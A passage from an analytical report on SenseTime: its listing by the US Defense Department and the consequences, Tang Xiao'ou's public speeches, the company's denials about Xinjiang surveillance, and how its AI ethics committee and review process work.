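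Some of that research spending may be due to the restrictions, since adapting models to many kinds of Chinese chip takes engineers' time. Competition also adds to it, because SenseTime has to keep releasing new models to stay in the generative AI market, where it competes with far larger companies such as Alibaba and with DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. The accounts don't show how much of the spending comes from each cause. Comparing SenseTime with its old face recognition rivals doesn't help much either, because Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk are all under US restrictions too.

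SenseTime has continued to grow. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 30.4% to 3.79 billion yuan, as SenseTime (2026) announced in November, and its overseas revenue more than doubled in the first half. The business review in its interim results doesn't mention American restrictions, but that is weak evidence that they no longer matter, because companies rarely dwell on such things in a document meant to encourage shareholders. The growth in overseas revenue is better evidence that the lists haven't stopped foreign customers from buying from SenseTime.

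### The Pentagon list

The Defense Department added SenseTime to its list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2025. Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* (2025) calls this primarily a "name and shame" list, with some secondary effects on military contracts and research funding. In June 2026 the department added 65 names and removed ten, but kept SenseTime on the list.

The stated grounds differ from those on the other two lists. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), SenseTime is indirectly affiliated with the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies. The notice also counts it as a contributor to the defence industry because of its affiliation with the industry ministry. It doesn't mention Xinjiang or face recognition among the grounds for listing SenseTime. Alibaba's entry gives the same grounds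 in the same words. NetPosa, SenseTime's former partner in SenseNets, is listed for a reason closer to the surveillance allegations, its affiliation with Chinese security forces.

A listed company can ask the department to reconsider. It can also sue, but judges generally defer to the government in these cases, and the department had successfully defended its use of the power up to June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

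Listing now has more legal force than it did when SenseTime was added. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy goods or services that include their products from other suppliers, with an exception for components. Another provision penalises contractors that hire the same lobbyists as listed companies. SenseTime is unlikely to supply the US military, so its direct loss is probably small, but American contractors that use its software in their products have more reason to worry.

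Investors have a different concern, which is that tougher sanctions could follow. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reported the same fear among Chinese technology companies. Congress has created a legal route for this by telling the president to report within two years on whether companies on the Pentagon list also qualify for the Treasury's NS-CMIC List. For most of them, being added to that list would mean a new ban on trading their securities. SenseTime is already under such a ban, but if the Treasury added the parent company too, the ban would clearly cover the shares that trade in Hong Kong, and the lawyers' 2021 argument would no longer hold.

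## What Tang and SenseTime said about responsible use

SenseTime answered the American accusations through unsigned statements and spokespeople. Its chief executive, Xu Li, spoke publicly about how governments should regulate face recognition. Tang seems to have said very little about either subject. Searches for his name alongside ethics, privacy and sanctions turned up no statement by him on Xinjiang. He spoke in public often, so he may have made one that the searches missed. The speeches described here don't show what he privately thought.

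### Tang's speeches

In February 2018 Tang spoke at MIT, which was launching a research programme called the Quest for Intelligence. Hawkins reports that he showed a photograph of his young son and asked the professors to remember the face when the boy applied for a place. According to his slides, SenseTime had 300,000 faces under study in 2015 and 200 million by 2017. Hawkins takes this as a sign that the company could work "unhindered by privacy laws", but she doesn't quote Tang as saying so. She also doesn't report where the 200 million faces came from or whether the people had consented.

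In September 2018, 13 months before the United States put SenseTime on the Entity List, Tang said more about the purpose of AI at the first World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The title of his talk punned on the Chinese word for love, *ai*, and meant roughly "AI, great love without borders". According to a transcript in CDA数据分析师's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018), he meant that AI should work with every traditional industry and make it more efficient, without trying to overthrow it, and that researchers should cooperate across borders. He also said the Pacific was big enough for both American and Chinese AI.

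Tang illustrated the talk by running about ten programs on a Chinese television drama. They recognised faces, ages and expressions, and located 240 points on each face. Police buy software with the same kinds of function, but the use Tang described was placing advertisements in films. Other speakers discussed ethics. Robin Li of the search company Baidu set out four ethical principles and warned about privacy, and Pony Ma of the internet company Tencent asked whether a human should always answer for what an AI decides. In this transcript, Tang came closest to the subject when he joked about a picture of a sheep with one eye bigger than the other, saying that AI isn't perfect and that sometimes "we" make mistakes too.

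Tang used the sheep to represent the company culture he wanted. He said many Chinese firms admired wolves, but he preferred partners to treat each other well, since nobody comes back to negotiate with someone who always wins. He wanted SenseTime to be a black sheep, meaning one that dared to innovate. After his death, an early employee told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that a black sheep also had to show compassion and do what it thought right. SenseTime's memorial page reprints this comment, but it is the employee's interpretation. It concerns how to behave in business and does not address which customers to refuse.

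Neither Tang nor Xu was available for interview when the South China Morning Post profiled the company in an article with photographs from August 2021. SenseTime was then preparing its share offering, and lawyers usually tell executives to say little at such times. At the company's 2022 meeting, Tang told employees that their difficulties grew every year but so did their opportunities, and that they were solving these problems so that the next generation wouldn't face them. He may have been thinking of the sanctions, but he doesn't mention them in the passage on the memorial page.

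Tang gave a talk called "Hello, Shanghai" at the Shanghai conference on 6 July 2023, five months before he died. According to Huanqiu's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), he presented his team's recent research, including a prize-winning paper and a three-dimensional model of a city. The account doesn't mention him discussing ethics or policing.

SenseTime's *Obituary* (2023) credits Tang with the company's mission, "Create a better AI-empowered future through innovation". The company had used nearly the same words to defend itself in December 2021.

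SenseTime attributed the phrase to Tang after his death, and it had used nearly the same words to defend itself in December 2021.

### What the executives said

Xu Li was more willing to discuss policy. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition, and reporters asked him about the ban at a company event in Beijing. He said in The Star's *Cities should regulate facial recognition instead of banning it, China’s SenseTime says* (2019) that governments should "craft regulations, instead of restricting use", and that guidelines should set out the conditions for using new technologies. This position is reasonable where a government is willing to restrain its own police.

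In SenseTime's 2022 white paper on AI governance, *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书*, Xu argued that regulating too early may hold AI back, while regulating too late may end in disaster and cost more to put right. Yang Fan, a co-founder who sat on the company's ethics committee, said in the same paper that companies should think and act a step ahead on governance and compliance. Neither mentions Xinjiang in these remarks.

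### The statements of 2019, 2020 and 2021

On 8 October 2019, as the Commerce Department was adding it to the Entity List, SenseTime (2019) said it was "deeply disappointed". It promised to work with the authorities to resolve the situation, and said it obeyed the law wherever it operated and was developing a code of AI ethics. The statement doesn't deny the allegations or mention Xinjiang, Uyghurs or the police. The only item in its list of applications that would obviously cover police cameras is "smart city".

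The American complaint was about the conduct of the Chinese state, so obeying local law doesn't answer it. In Xinjiang the authorities make the rules, enforce them and buy the cameras. A supplier that delivers what the police order is probably acting legally, whatever the police do with it. Building software that labels people by ethnicity could even comply with the police ministry's standard. Compliance would answer a different charge, such as that SenseTime had collected images of faces without the consent Chinese law required.

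SenseTime might also have argued that a Chinese company can't easily refuse the security services, let alone criticise them in public. That difficulty could explain why the statement is so vague. But the argument would excuse involvement in the surveillance without disproving it.

By May 2020 the company was much blunter, telling Hawkins that its technology "has never been applied for any unethical practices" and that it contested claims about its involvement in "the so-called repression in Xinjiang". This answers the accusation of involvement, but it is a very broad claim for a software company. Xu had said the previous September that police bought SenseTime's technology through third parties, and a supplier may not know what such customers do with it. The word "so-called" also weakens the denial, because someone who doesn't accept that there is any repression can deny taking part in it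 even if the software is running on police cameras there.

SenseTime also told Hawkins that its technology was not used in Xinjiang, a more useful claim because a contract or police record could disprove it. But in the replies she quotes, the company doesn't explain why it had set up a policing business with Leon, the Xinjiang contractor. Fidelity, an American investor in SenseTime, told her that the company had assured it of "strict compliance procedures", but Fidelity didn't describe them or say that it had tested them.

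SenseTime published its *Company Statement* (2021) on 11 December, the day after the Treasury announced its investment ban. The company called the accusations "unfounded" and regretted being "caught in the middle of geopolitical tension". This denial presumably covered the Treasury's central finding, that a SenseTime subsidiary had developed software to identify Uyghurs. But the company didn't say whether it had ever built such software, and it didn't mention the patent application, whose references to Uyghurs its spokeswoman had called "regrettable" that January. It also slightly weakened its claim about complying with the law, now saying it had done so "in all material respects".

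The complaint about geopolitics has some merit. The Entity List decision came during a trade war, and Matt Sheehan, who writes about Chinese technology, told Hawkins that people in China saw it as an attempt to undercut leading Chinese firms. American officials may well have wanted to slow a competitor. That motive would be a reason to examine their evidence carefully, but it has no bearing on whether SenseTime built the software.

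### The code and the committee

The 2021 statement also relied on a finished Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development and an AI Ethics Council, neither of which had existed when the Commerce Department acted. SenseTime founded the council, which its Chinese documents call the AI Ethics and Governance Committee, in January 2020, three months after the Entity List decision. In *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022), a report on its ethics work, SenseTime attributes the timing to China's creation of a national committee on the ethics of science in October 2019.

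The three principles of SenseTime's ethics policy are that AI should be human-centred, controllable and sustainable. Being human-centred includes protecting human rights and privacy and applying technology without bias. But a heading in SenseTime's *平衡发展的 AI 伦理观* (2021) calls the right to development the greatest human right, which is close to the Chinese government's position. The privacy rule in the 2022 white paper allows the company's products to process sensitive personal information with the person's explicit consent or in circumstances specified by law. Police surveillance that the law authorises could therefore comply with the rule without anybody's consent.

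According to CUHK's *Appendix 3*, the United Nations chose the code as a key reference for one of its resource guides. This doesn't mean that UN officials inspected SenseTime's products or contracts.

The committee had six members in 2022, four company executives and two outside experts, and answered to SenseTime's board. Its chair, Zhang Wang, is a SenseTime vice president. The company's advisers on its 2022 ethics reports included Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is also a SenseTime director and chairs the board's governance committee, according to SenseTime's *Overview of Corporate Governance*. The stock exchange's rules class him as independent, but as a director he is less of an outsider than an auditor would be.

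SenseTime's ethics handbook, *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (December 2025), describes how a review works. A product team opens a case on an internal platform and fills in a questionnaire about its product. Ethics staff then grade the product, and the grade determines what happens next.

| Grade | Kind of product | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Contains no machine learning | The review ends |
| E1 | No obvious effect on safety, individual rights, fair markets or the environment | Review before release |
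| E2 | Indirect or potentially important effect on these | Review before release, later checks on some products |
| E3 | Direct effect on these | Review before release, later checks on every product |
| E4 | Breaks the law or SenseTime's principles | The team changes the design or drops it |

A product that fails the review before release goes back to its team for changes. On paper, the company can also halt a project midway or withdraw a product already on sale.

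A face recognition system for city police would probably be E3, because it directly affects individual rights, and SenseTime could sell it after a full review. Software that picks out Uyghurs ought to be E4 under the principle of applying technology without bias, but the handbook doesn't mention ethnicity recognition, so the rating depends on how staff interpret that principle. The white paper gives some reason to doubt that they would choose E4. It says that users mistake the temporarily poor performance of a newly installed system for discrimination. That can happen, but the objection to an ethnicity classifier applies even when it performs well.

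The process also focuses on products, while the allegations are largely about customers. The same face matching software can open an office door or check people outside a mosque. The internal rules listed in SenseTime's handbook include a code of conduct for its suppliers but none for its customers. Staff may survey customers during the later checks, although this would be difficult when the police have bought the system through another company.

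The 2022 reports and the 2025 handbook don't give the number of products SenseTime has reviewed, refused or withdrawn. They do give other figures, such as the 36 detailed indicators the company uses to assess risk and its library of more than a hundred ethics cases from around the world. The white paper's one worked example of ethical design is a robot that plays Chinese chess with children. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents whether the committee has ever turned down a sale to the police. SenseTime's goals for 2026 and 2027 include publishing reports on its ethics reviews.

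In January 2025 SenseTime passed a pilot certification for ethics committees that China's science ministry and market regulator had launched together. This outside check is better than none, but it covers only how a company manages its committee. Because it is a Chinese government scheme, it is also unlikely to reassure critics whose complaint is about that government.

### Standards and the latest policy

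SenseTime has also helped write the rules for its industry. It took a leading role in China's work on national face recognition standards in 2019, and the handbook says it helped draft an international standard, IEEE 2790, at about that time. In 2025 the chair of its ethics committee became joint head of the group working on national standards for AI governance. Companies in most countries contribute to technical standards because they know the technology, but when SenseTime cites compliance with Chinese standards, it may be citing rules it helped write.

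The handbook also complicates the company's defence that its 2019 patent application predated its code of ethics. In it, SenseTime says it first published AI ethics principles in 2017, and that these included being human-centred. Principles on a website are less than a full code, and the company may be presenting its history as more consistent than it was. But if the 2017 date is right, SenseTime had committed itself to being human-centred two years before its patent application described a search for a bearded Uyghur man.

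In 2022, the design rules listed "respect human rights" and "no bias" as separate requirements. The 2025 list instead requires protection of individuals' legal rights, such as privacy and reputation, and treats bias as a matter of data quality. The general principles still include human rights and unbiased use. The handbook also bases AI ethics on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which forbids arbitrary detention and racial discrimination regardless of local law. A note under that passage describes the definition as provisional and "for reference only".
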